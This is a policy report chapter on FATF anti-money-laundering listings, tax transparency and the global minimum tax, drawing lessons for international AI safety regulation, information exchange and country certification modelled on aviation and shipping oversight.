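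FATF's black list currently contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only closer checks on Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries a US Treasury notice. Countermeasures can include limiting business with the country or refusing to let its banks open branches.

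FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the longer grey list, named 22 jurisdictions in June. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, leaving 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

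### South Africa's six years

South Africa is a FATF member with large, well-regulated banks. When assessors visited in October and November 2019, the country had just been through the years of "state capture", in which politically connected businesspeople looted public companies and moved much of the money abroad. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) led the assessment, as it sometimes does in place of a team of peers.

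The plenary adopted the report in June 2021. It found South Africa deficient on 20 of the 40 Recommendations and rated it moderate or low on all 11 outcomes. Under that round's criteria, a country could enter the process that can lead to listing if it was deficient on 20 Recommendations, or if it was weak on nine outcomes, with at least two of those rated low. South Africa met both criteria.

South Africa's government had until October 2022 to show progress. That December, Parliament passed two laws amending the rules on companies, trusts, banks and terrorist financing. The laws fixed much of the legal framework but came too late to produce cases. In February 2023, FATF put the country on the grey list with a plan of 22 actions. Among other things, South Africa had to give investigators prompt access to accurate ownership information, prosecute more complex laundering and seize more criminal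 assets.

South Africa found it easier to change its laws than the work of its prosecutors. By February 2025, it had completed 20 of the 22 actions, and the last two concerned investigating and prosecuting serious money laundering and terrorist financing. In June, FATF accepted that these were complete. A team then visited the country to check that the reforms were real and likely to last, and the FATF plenary removed South Africa from the list on 24 October 2025, together with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria.

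The process took six years from the first visit, which is a long time compared with the life of an AI model. It forced the government to show results as well as laws, but the test for leaving is still fairly modest. FATF (2026) describes the final visit as a check that implementation "has begun and is being sustained" and that the political commitment remains, so a country can pass while laundering is still common.

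Other countries have found it harder to leave. Haiti joined the list in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023. Both have missed every deadline in their plans, and FATF has responded by encouraging them to finish as soon as possible. Delay can also draw a stronger warning, as when FATF put Vietnam on notice in October for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

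### Why banks and investors react

FATF does not ask anyone to punish a grey-listed country. Its June 2026 statement does not even call for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks banks make on risky customers. It also discourages "derisking", in which a bank cuts off a whole class of customers because checking each one would cost too much.

Banks often react anyway, because they have more to lose than to gain. A bank in a small country needs a correspondent bank, a larger foreign bank that makes payments for it in dollars or euros. The larger bank may earn little from the relationship, but it may be heavily fined if it handles criminal money. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over failures that let Mexican drug cartels launder money. The grey list gives the larger bank's compliance staff an easily defended reason to ask for more documents, charge more or end the relationship.

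Governments add to the pressure by passing the list on to banks and other businesses. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, in *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), tells businesses they need to keep up with both lists. In its notice, the US Treasury asks banks to consider FATF's position when they review their policies. The European Union goes further and legally requires banks to apply enhanced due diligence to countries on its own high-risk list, even though FATF did not ask for it. The EU bases that list largely on FATF's, and added South Africa a few months after FATF grey-listed it.

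*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold, estimated the effect on investment using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They compared capital flows in years when a country was on the grey list with flows in other years. Other things also influence these flows, so they used a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for.

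They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, which include bank loans, by 3.6%. These three figures add up to more than the total because they come from separate estimates.

An effect of that size would be severe, but it may not be typical. FATF tends to list countries with weak institutions, and a corruption scandal or political crisis can both scare off investors and lead to a listing. Control variables solve this problem only if they measure what worried investors. South Africa's Treasury expected a much milder effect, partly because none of the 22 actions FATF asked of the country concerned banks' own preventive controls.

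Studies of how listing affects cross-border banking have had mixed results. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It found that the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10% after a grey-listing, while the number the country sent did not change. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) examined banking flows for 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no general effect from listing. The evidence suggests that listing harms some countries, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of the effect for all of them.

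Enforcement also depends on whether governments respond to the threat. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), political scientist Julia Morse followed countries over time to measure how soon each made terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF requires. Listed countries did so sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Morse's explanation is that banks and investors find FATF's ratings credible enough to use, and governments competing for foreign capital cannot ignore them. Morse calls this process "unofficial market enforcement".

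Thailand shows the difference between criticism and market pressure. FATF first criticized the country publicly in 2010. The government promised reforms but did not complete them. In February 2012, FATF moved Thailand to a more serious list. Thai banks worried about their foreign business, and parliament passed the missing legislation within about a year. FATF ended its monitoring in 2013.

Listing a country avoids a drawback of ordinary trade penalties, which also hurt the state that imposes them. Banks avoid listed countries to protect themselves, so no government has to organise a boycott. But how well listing works depends on how much the country needs foreign finance. FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, with little effect on a government that sanctions had already cut off from most of the banking system.

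The burden also falls on people who did nothing wrong. Migrants may pay more to send money home, and charities may lose their bank accounts. FATF asks countries not to disrupt remittances or humanitarian aid, but private banks don't have to consider these harms when deciding which customers are worth keeping.

### Compliance on paper

Morse's study measured new laws, but FATF's own figures show that practice lags far behind them. Its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* found that countries' average technical compliance had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. Yet 97% of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector.

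FATF's rules require anyone who sets up companies for clients to verify who those clients are. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) tested whether firms do this in practice. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a confidential company and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some came from a customer in a low-risk country and included nothing suspicious. Others came from a customer whose profile suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned FATF's rules, or offered extra money to avoid them.

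Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to follow them. An offer to pay extra for secrecy made firms less likely to ask for documents. Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, differences between the firms cannot easily explain these effects.

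The results also showed that firms in traditional tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules more often than firms in rich OECD countries, contrary to a common assumption. Firms in the United States were among the least compliant. International bodies had threatened the havens with listing for years, so the pattern is consistent with the idea that outside pressure can change conduct. It also suggests that the countries applying the pressure had not faced it themselves.

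Another measure is how much criminal money governments recover. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) put the sum laundered worldwide in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion. It estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of this, and probably about 0.2%, or roughly $3 billion. Europol (2016), the EU's police agency, found in *Does Crime Still Pay?* that EU authorities ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. FATF has more recently acknowledged "low levels of recovery of criminal assets around the world" and issued new guidance on asset recovery.

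Pol (2020) estimates in *Anti-money laundering* that the rules cost businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. That comparison leaves out the crimes that the rules may deter and the cases that police solve with financial records. Nobody knows how much money is laundered, so every recovery rate is based on a guess. But even if the estimates are far off, governments still fail to recover most criminal proceeds. Listing countries has been much more effective at getting governments to adopt laws than at taking money from criminals.

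### Does FATF spare the powerful?

None of the 18 jurisdictions now on the grey list is an individual member of FATF, and no G7 country has ever been on any of its lists. Critics argue that a club of strong states writes the rules and then punishes weak ones for breaking them. FATF's treatment of Russia and the United States partly supports this criticism, although the two cases differ.

Russia was on FATF's first blacklist, which named 15 jurisdictions in 2000. It reformed its laws, left the list in 2002 and became a member the next year. FATF suspended it on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because the war violated the organisation's principles. This was FATF's first suspension of a member, and it still stands. But suspension only keeps Russia out of meetings and decisions. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, which would have meant telling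 banks everywhere to treat Russian transactions as dangerous. The plenary has not agreed. It works by consensus, and its members include China, India and other states that have kept close economic ties with Russia.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) criticised the United States in 2006 and 2016 because the authorities often could not find out who owned American companies. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that tens of millions of companies had to report their owners to the Treasury from January 2024. FATF raised the country's technical compliance rating on company ownership in March 2024.

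The Treasury then suspended the duty for American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only some foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report, and only about owners who are not Americans. According to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*, nearly two dozen US states have sued, arguing that the government cannot repeal an act of Congress on its own.

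FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. Pycraft (2026) quotes its main findings in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. The assessors called the American system mature and highly capable, with high or substantial effectiveness on nine of the 11 outcomes. They rated it low on the other two, which cover company ownership and the supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar professions. According to the report, the narrowed company ownership rule covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original would have covered 32 million companies. The Treasury also plans to delete the information Americans have already filed.

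The United States went into enhanced follow-up but not onto the grey list, and has three years to complete reforms that include ending the exemption for Americans. Yet at least eight jurisdictions still on the list, including Angola, Bolivia and Kenya, have to improve their ownership information or enforce their rules on it before they can leave.

FATF can reply that it applied its rules correctly. Those eight jurisdictions also had serious problems in other areas, whereas the United States had only two weak outcomes and did well on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. It was far from meeting the criteria under which South Africa was listed. FATF has also listed its own members when they met the criteria, including South Africa, Iceland in 2019 and Türkiye in 2021. Formal ratings therefore explain much of the pattern without deliberate favouritism.

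But the criteria themselves favour large, capable states. They count weak areas but give little weight to the harm each one does abroad. One gap in the United States, where anyone in the world may want to own a company, can help more criminals than ten gaps in South Sudan. A rich country can also hire specialists to collect the statistics and draft the laws that assessors look for. The United Arab Emirates, a major financial centre, left the grey list in 2024 after two years, while Haiti has been on it for more than five.

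Politics also plays a role. In 2021, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, reportedly told members of the ruling party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. This shows that India saw the process as a way to put pressure on a rival. It does not prove that the listing was wrong, since Pakistan had a long action plan and real deficiencies.

FATF has changed some of its procedures in response to such complaints. In October 2024, it raised the level of financial assets at which a country normally becomes a priority for review from $5 billion to $10 billion. It also decided that it would normally not list the poorest countries unless they posed a significant risk, and that it could observe them for up to two years instead of one. FATF expected these changes to roughly halve the number of poor countries listed after its reviews. The new round of evaluations, which began with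 Belgium and Malaysia, puts more weight on results and gives countries three years to make the most important reforms. Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended meetings as guests, but guests do not take part in decisions as members do.

These reforms should protect some weak states, but they do little to restrain strong ones. A small economy loses access to foreign finance when banks become nervous about dealing with it. Even if the plenary agreed to list the United States, few banks could stop doing business with it, because it issues the dollar, has the world's largest capital markets and supplies much of that foreign finance. Proposals to copy FATF for AI face the same difficulty, since the states with the leading developers also have the technology that other states want to buy.

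## How does tax cooperation stop states from undercutting each other?

A tax haven is a country or territory that attracts foreign money by offering low taxes, secrecy or both. A small state can profit greatly by undercutting others. Suppose companies move $10 billion of profits from countries with a 25% tax rate to a haven that charges 1%. The haven gains $100 million, and the other countries lose $2.5 billion. A state with lax AI rules could gain similarly. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, predicts that effective AI regulation would push some AI work offshore, much as wealthy people hide assets behind chains of foreign shell companies.

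No state can order a tax haven to raise its taxes, so governments have made havens less useful to their customers. Tax authorities now share information about foreigners' bank accounts, which makes it harder for individuals to hide wealth. Many countries have also adopted a 15% minimum tax on large companies, which other states can collect if a haven does not. The OECD and the G20 led both efforts, but national tax authorities carry them out.

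### How states share bank information

People usually owe tax at home on the interest and dividends they earn abroad. If the foreign bank keeps their accounts secret, the tax authority has to trust them to declare the income. Before the recent reforms, most people did not declare it. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that more than 90% of offshore financial wealth escaped the tax authorities at that time.

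The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which is based at the OECD and has 172 members, oversees two ways of sharing information. The older is exchange on request, in which one tax authority asks another about a particular taxpayer. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the G20 countries pressed each tax haven to sign at least twelve agreements to answer such requests. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this had little effect. A tax authority needed grounds for suspicion before it could ask, and it rarely had any because the accounts were secret. The network of agreements also had gaps.

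Automatic exchange gives tax authorities data on their residents' foreign accounts without their having to suspect a particular taxpayer first. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD drew up in 2014, a bank has to find out which of its customers are tax residents of other countries. It reports their balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to its own tax authority. Once a year, that authority sends the data to the countries where the customers live. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank also has to identify the people who control it.

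The first exchanges took place in 2017, and most countries, including Switzerland, joined in 2018. They covered 111 million accounts in 2021. By 2024, the total had reached 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*. By the end of 2025, 116 jurisdictions were exchanging data automatically, and another 13 had promised to start by 2028.

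Members of the Global Forum also review one another's laws and practice. To assess how well a jurisdiction exchanges tax information on request, they check whether it keeps ownership and bank records, whether its tax authority can obtain them and whether it answers other countries promptly. They rate it on the same four-step scale that FATF uses for technical compliance. In July 2025, 89% of the jurisdictions reviewed had one of the top two ratings, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Transparency, Info Exchange Have Gotten Better, OECD Says* (2025). A low rating can put a jurisdiction on the European Union's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions, which works much like a FATF listing.

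Ratings for automatic exchange have been worse. Boas and colleagues cite an OECD assessment that found 36% of 101 jurisdictions only partially compliant or non-compliant. They suspect the true share is higher, because reviewers can miss banks that help customers hide.

American pressure helped bring about the automatic exchange of tax information. A 2010 law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, told foreign banks to report their American customers or pay a tax on income they received from the United States. Nearly all of them agreed to report. This is an example of conditional market access, in which a state lets foreign firms do business with it only if they meet its standard. But the United States has never joined the Common Reporting Standard, and it sends other countries less information than it asks of them.

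### Did people stop hiding money?

An early study, *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020), used international banking data for 2014 to 2017 to compare foreign deposits in tax havens with foreign deposits elsewhere, which the new standard should not have reduced. It found that deposits in havens fell by 11.5%, or about $45 billion, while foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. Some people had apparently moved their money to the one large financial centre outside the system. The data end before most countries had exchanged any information, so the study mainly measures how people reacted to the prospect of exposure.

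Boas and colleagues were the first to use the bank reports themselves. Denmark's tax authority gave them access to the roughly 650,000 reports it receives from abroad each year, which they matched to the income, wealth and international bank transfers of the whole population. To find out how much hidden money people moved back to Denmark, they compared transfers from people's own foreign accounts with payments from other people, which would not be expected to change. They also ran an experiment with random audits.

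They estimate that automatic exchange reduced the offshore tax gap, meaning the wealth hidden from the tax authority, by about 70% compared with what would have happened otherwise:

- Danes brought home about 40% of the wealth that would have stayed hidden, with most of the effect coming from the richest 0.1% of households.
- They began to declare another 20%, and the number of people reporting foreign financial income tripled.
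- A further 10% remained undeclared but became visible to the tax authority, which could tax it by carrying out more audits.

The 70% figure therefore includes some money that Denmark had only become able to tax. Even without that money, the effect is very large for an arrangement in which no country can directly punish another's banks.

The gain in tax compliance may be smaller outside Denmark. In *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, a summary of the Danish research, the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation warns that developing countries may benefit less if they lack the capacity to process the reports. But Boas and colleagues cite more recent studies of France, South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements.

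The remaining evasion shows that such a system depends on each state policing its own banks. The Danish researchers looked at people who had moved money to or from their own accounts abroad, and whose banks should therefore have reported them. In nearly 30% of these cases, no report had arrived. Denmark cannot audit a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's tax authority gains no revenue by doing so on Denmark's behalf. Research cited by Parrinello found that the standard increased the money people brought home by up to 73% where havens enforced it strictly, but that people did not respond where enforcement was weak.

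Gaps in the rules also let some customers avoid being reported. Leaked data from a bank in the Isle of Man showed that the bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth held there by residents of participating countries. It could leave this reporting to investment funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which the customers controlled. Other people bought assets the standard did not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. Governments have since agreed to share information on crypto-assets and real estate too, but many have not yet put these plans into effect.

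### A minimum tax with a backstop

Companies can avoid tax without hiding anything. A multinational can give its patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties for using them. The payments reduce its profits in high-tax countries and increase them in the haven. Tax officials call this base erosion and profit shifting, or BEPS.

The OECD and G20 agreed on measures against tax undercutting in 2015. The countries that have joined, now 147, form a group called the Inclusive Framework. Each promises to meet four minimum standards and accept peer review of its progress. The standards require it to remove harmful tax breaks, stop companies from abusing tax treaties, exchange reports on where large multinationals earn profits and pay tax, and settle tax disputes with other countries more effectively. But a tax haven could meet all four standards and still charge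 no corporate tax.

In October 2021, more than 135 jurisdictions agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15%. This part of the agreement, called Pillar Two, applies to groups of companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Jurisdictions do not have to adopt the tax, but they must accept that others will apply it, including to their own companies, as the OECD's *Administrative Guidance Global Anti-Base Erosion Rules (Pillar Two)* (2023) explains. A tax haven can still set its own rate, but it can no longer guarantee that the companies it attracts will pay no more than that.

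If a group pays less than 15% in some country, the difference is the top-up tax:

top-up = (15% − rate paid) × (profit − carve-out)

The carve-out exempts a modest return on staff and physical assets from the top-up tax, so that countries can still use low taxes to attract real factories and offices. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a haven that charges 5%. Without the carve-out, it pays $5 million there and owes a 10% top-up, or $10 million, to reach the 15% minimum. A $5 million carve-out would reduce the top-up to 10% of $95 million, or $9.5 million.

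Countries may collect the top-up in a fixed order, which prevents them from charging it twice:

1. The haven can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters collects it from the parent company.
3. If that country has no such rule, a country that is home to another parent company further down the chain of ownership collects it.
4. If some of the top-up still remains, other countries where the group operates collect it, usually by refusing to let its local companies deduct some of their expenses.

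The OECD's *FAQs on Model GloBE Rules* calls the last of these rules a backstop. The countries that use it divide the top-up according to where the group has its employees and physical assets, weighting the two equally. A country with 60% of the employees and 40% of the assets would get half, or $5 million in this example.

| Who applies the rules | Haven collects | Headquarters country collects | Other countries collect | Group pays |
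|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5m | $0 | $0 | $5m |
| Haven | $15m | $0 | $0 | $15m |
| Headquarters country, but not the haven | $5m | $10m | $0 | $15m |
| Only other countries | $5m | $0 | $10m | $15m |

Once another country is ready to collect the top-up tax, the group pays $15 million whatever the haven does. If the haven stays out, it gives up $10 million in revenue without saving the group anything. Unlike a trade penalty, the tax also raises money for the state that enforces it.

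The incentive appears to work. Ireland long attracted multinationals with a 12.5% tax rate, and it now expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, despite earlier fears that companies would leave (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). By mid-2026, the OECD's register listed 50 jurisdictions with a qualifying domestic top-up tax and 44 with a qualifying rule for parent companies, according to the tax news service Regfollower.

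A haven has this incentive only if enough other countries apply the rules. Cui, in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, examines the popular idea that the first 20 or so adopters already formed a "critical mass". The incentive depends on which countries have adopted the rules, because a group with its headquarters and all its operations in countries without them would still pay only $5 million.

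States can also still compete above the floor. A group that would pay 25% at home still saves $10 million by moving $100 million of profit to a country that charges 15%. And a haven can collect the tax and return some of it through subsidies or tax credits. Speck asks whether states will now compete in this way instead. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that loopholes had already halved the tax's expected revenue, from close to 10% of all corporate tax receipts.

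### The exception for American companies

The United States helped negotiate the minimum tax but never adopted it. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Members of Congress then proposed section 899, known as the "revenge tax", which would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes they considered unfair. Congress dropped the proposal in June 2025, and the G7 announced an understanding to exempt American multinationals from much of the minimum tax, as the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton recounts in *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

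On 5 January 2026, the Inclusive Framework agreed on the details of a "side-by-side" package, which exempts groups from the parent-company rule and the backstop if their home country's tax system is strict enough. Among other conditions, that country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a domestic minimum tax of at least 15%. Only the United States qualified initially, and the exemption covers financial years that begin in 2026 or later, according to the accounting firm RSM's *OECD's ‘side-by-side’ package offers a path for US multinational enterprises* (2026). American groups remain subject to the full rules for 2024 and 2025, according to EY (2026), another accounting firm. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, and the Framework's members will review the exemption by 2029.

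The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes, so Ireland can still charge 15% on what American companies earn there. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* stresses that this protects every country's right to be first to tax profits earned within its borders.

But the exemption means that a haven that has not adopted the tax may again be able to offer American companies a lower bill by staying out. If the group in the earlier example is American, other countries can no longer collect the missing $10 million, so the group pays $5 million plus whatever the United States charges on its foreign profits. The American system lets companies average their taxes across countries, so high taxes in one place can make up for low taxes in another.

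*G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, reports that China, Poland and the Czech Republic objected during the negotiations because their own companies would not qualify for the same advantage. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns against tax avoidance, called the result flawed but better than abandoning the minimum tax or facing American retaliation. That seems right, because the tax still applies to most of the world's other large companies and host countries keep their strongest tool. But the deal shows that a powerful state can negotiate an exemption from a backstop when it can credibly threaten the states that would enforce it.

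### Developing countries turn to the United Nations

Many developing countries object to the way the OECD has led these reforms. The OECD's members are mostly rich, and other countries joined the Inclusive Framework after the OECD and G20 had settled much of the agenda. The rules on sharing bank data also work against poorer states. A country has to send data to receive it, so one that lacks the computer systems and staff to do so may get nothing, even though few people hide money there.

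African governments led a campaign to move tax negotiations to the United Nations, where every country has a vote. Talks on a UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation began in 2025, and the United States walked out at the start. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes the plan as a general treaty with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on disputes.

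The convention is still a draft. Negotiators are holding their sixth session in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026, and they plan three more in 2027 before submitting the text to the General Assembly that September. The United Nations' *Co-Lead’s Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), a January draft, would have recognised a right to tax wherever companies create value, have their markets, generate revenue or do business. After the August talks, Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) reported that states still disagreed about taxing rights and the OECD's authority. A revised draft of 16 November left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

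Delegates in Nairobi have also argued about how strictly to limit undercutting. The campaign group Tax Justice Network reports in its running record, *UN tax convention* (2025), that India proposed defining harmful tax practices to include any practice that erodes another country's tax base. The African Group wanted states to promise to "adopt" measures against such practices rather than "explore" them. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change. The draft did not require any state to end its existing harmful practices. Including more states may make the rules more legitimate, but so far it has not made them stricter.

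### What AI regulators could exchange

Parts of an information exchange for AI already have support. *Physical AI* (2026) calls for common categories of incidents, compatible records and safety notifications across borders. It argues that countries need compatible evidence more than identical laws. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* describes a single global regulator as unlikely and recommends national rules that can work together. The table below is an illustration, not a published proposal, and combines these ideas with the procedure for bank data.

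| Information | Who reports it to the national regulator | Which other states receive it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | The developer | States where the developer plans to offer the model | Before release |
| Serious incidents, including theft of model weights | The developer or a company using the model | States that the incident could affect | Within days |
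| Large purchases or rentals of compute | Chip sellers and cloud companies | The home states of the buyer and its ultimate owner | When the deal is made |

Suppose an AI company in country A sets up a shell company in country B, which rents 50,000 advanced chips in country C. A's regulator might never learn of the project on its own. Under this system, the cloud company in C would have to find out who ultimately controlled its customer and report the rental to C's regulator, which would pass the report to the regulators in A and B. A's regulator could then ask the developer what it was training. Exchange on request would still be useful for follow-up questions, such as how the developer tested a particular safeguard.

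Experience with bank accounts suggests several ways to improve reporting on AI chips. Large cloud companies have reputations to protect, so they should report on all the chips they host rather than leave this to small resellers. Regulators also need an independent way to find missing reports, as the Danish researchers did with bank transfers. They could check the reports against chip makers' sales records. Rules that covered only rented chips would encourage developers to buy their own, just as rules on bank accounts led some tax evaders to buy houses. Poorer countries should receive warnings even if they have no data to offer in return.

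Other problems are specific to AI. Unlike a bank balance, a test result depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out a dangerous capability, so states would first need to agree on methods. They would also have to restrict the most sensitive details to regulators with secure systems. Even then, a government might refuse to tell a military rival about its most capable models. Yearly reports are frequent enough for taxing dividends but would be far too slow for reporting stolen model weights.

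### A minimum safety standard with a backstop

Information would help a state recognise a dangerous developer, but it would not make the developer's home state act. A minimum standard with backstop is a common floor that other states may enforce on a firm when its home state does not. Garbarino's *The International Tax Regulatory Approach as a Model for Platform Content Moderation* uses tax cooperation as a model for policing content on online platforms. The example below illustrates how the same approach could work for AI safety.

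States would agree on a few requirements for frontier models, such as testing by independent experts and strong protection for model weights. The developer's home state would have the first right to enforce them. If it enforced them, other states would accept its decision, and the developer would avoid repeated inspections abroad. If it didn't, the duty would pass to the state where the developer's parent company was based. If that state also failed to act, any state where the developer offered its model or rented computers could require the missing tests at the developer's expense and block the model until the developer passed them.

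Suppose the full safety programme costs $100 million and the developer expects to earn $1 billion from its model, including $600 million in states that enforce the standard. Moving to a lax state would no longer save the developer anything, because skipping the programme would lose it $600 million to save $100 million. But if it expected only $60 million from those states, it would do better to abandon their markets. The backstop works on a profit-seeking company only if:

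profit from the enforcing states > cost of meeting the standard

A club of large markets could therefore start without every country. *AI regulation*, an article on how states and companies compete over AI rules, also predicts pressure on countries to harmonise their rules in clubs. However, a company's home state would gain less from enforcing AI rules than a tax haven gains from enforcing the minimum tax. Ireland earns billions by enforcing the tax, while a state that enforced AI rules could only charge fees and spare its companies foreign inspections.

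States would also have to expect demands for exceptions like the American one. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and either government could insist that its own rules were good enough. Under the tax agreement, host countries accepted the American system but kept the right to tax profits on their own territory. For AI, countries could recognise another country's safety rules as equivalent while keeping the right to block a particular model at home. That would protect their markets, but someone in another country could still use the model to attack them.

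The comparison with tax fails most seriously on timing. Companies had until June 2026 to file their first minimum tax returns, for profits earned in 2024. If a tax authority later finds that a company owes another $10 million, it can collect the money with interest, and the delay does little harm. But if a developer publishes a model's weights and testers later find that the model can help make a biological weapon, the developer cannot recall the copies, whatever penalty it faces. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot undo the damage the model has already caused or retrieve weights that thieves have copied.

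An AI backstop would therefore have to operate before release, and some requirements, such as securing the weights, would have to apply during training. Foreign regulators have little power at that stage. They can keep an unsafe product out of their markets, but they cannot guard a data centre in another country. A developer that gives its model away or uses it only internally may have no foreign sales to lose. States would then need to withhold something the developer needed, such as advanced chips. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that future regulations will restrict access to powerful AI technology in countries that govern it poorly. Before cutting off a whole country, states would need a reliable way to judge how well it regulates its developers.

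## What would it look like to certify countries for AI safety?

Jurisdictional certification is an international finding that a state regulates AI to an agreed standard. It covers a whole country, whereas an ordinary safety certificate covers a firm or a product. In 2023, Trager and colleagues set out the most developed proposal, in which governments would found an International AI Organization (IAIO) to audit national AI regulators and certify the countries that met the standard. Certified countries would restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. The plan draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and two United Nations agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

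### How auditors check aviation and shipping regulators

ICAO writes minimum safety standards for its 193 member states. National authorities license pilots and inspect airlines, and ICAO audits those authorities. Its auditors work through a fixed list of questions on topics such as aviation law, staff training and accident investigation. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions for which its evidence satisfies the auditors.

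From 2005 to 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member to host at least one. It moved to continuous monitoring in 2013. Governments now file evidence online, and ICAO can confirm a change in the law without a visit. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of about 69% for its audits from 2022 to 2024. Countries scored lowest on practical work, with 57% for resolving known safety problems and 63% each for surveillance and qualified staff.

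ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national regulators can bar it from their markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries against ICAO's standards. It judges a country's oversight, not individual airlines, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. It can bar the airlines of a country that fails, though the penalty is sometimes milder. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica after an assessment in 2018, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US services but not start new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

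Countries that fail can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

The IMO does similar work for shipping. Its audits became mandatory in 2016, and the first cycle, now complete, covered 168 states, or 94% of its members. The second cycle starts in July 2027, so some governments will have gone more than ten years between audits. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)*, which drew lessons from 82 of the audits, found recurring failures to put mandatory rules into effect. Ports can penalize a country that falls short by detaining its ships or refusing them entry, and ships that have called at that country's ports may face extra inspections elsewhere.

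Trager and colleagues find aviation's record encouraging. They count 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and navigation must explain much of that improvement, and no comparable group of countries stayed outside ICAO to show what would have happened without it. Still, aviation and shipping show that even rival governments will let foreign officials grade their regulators.

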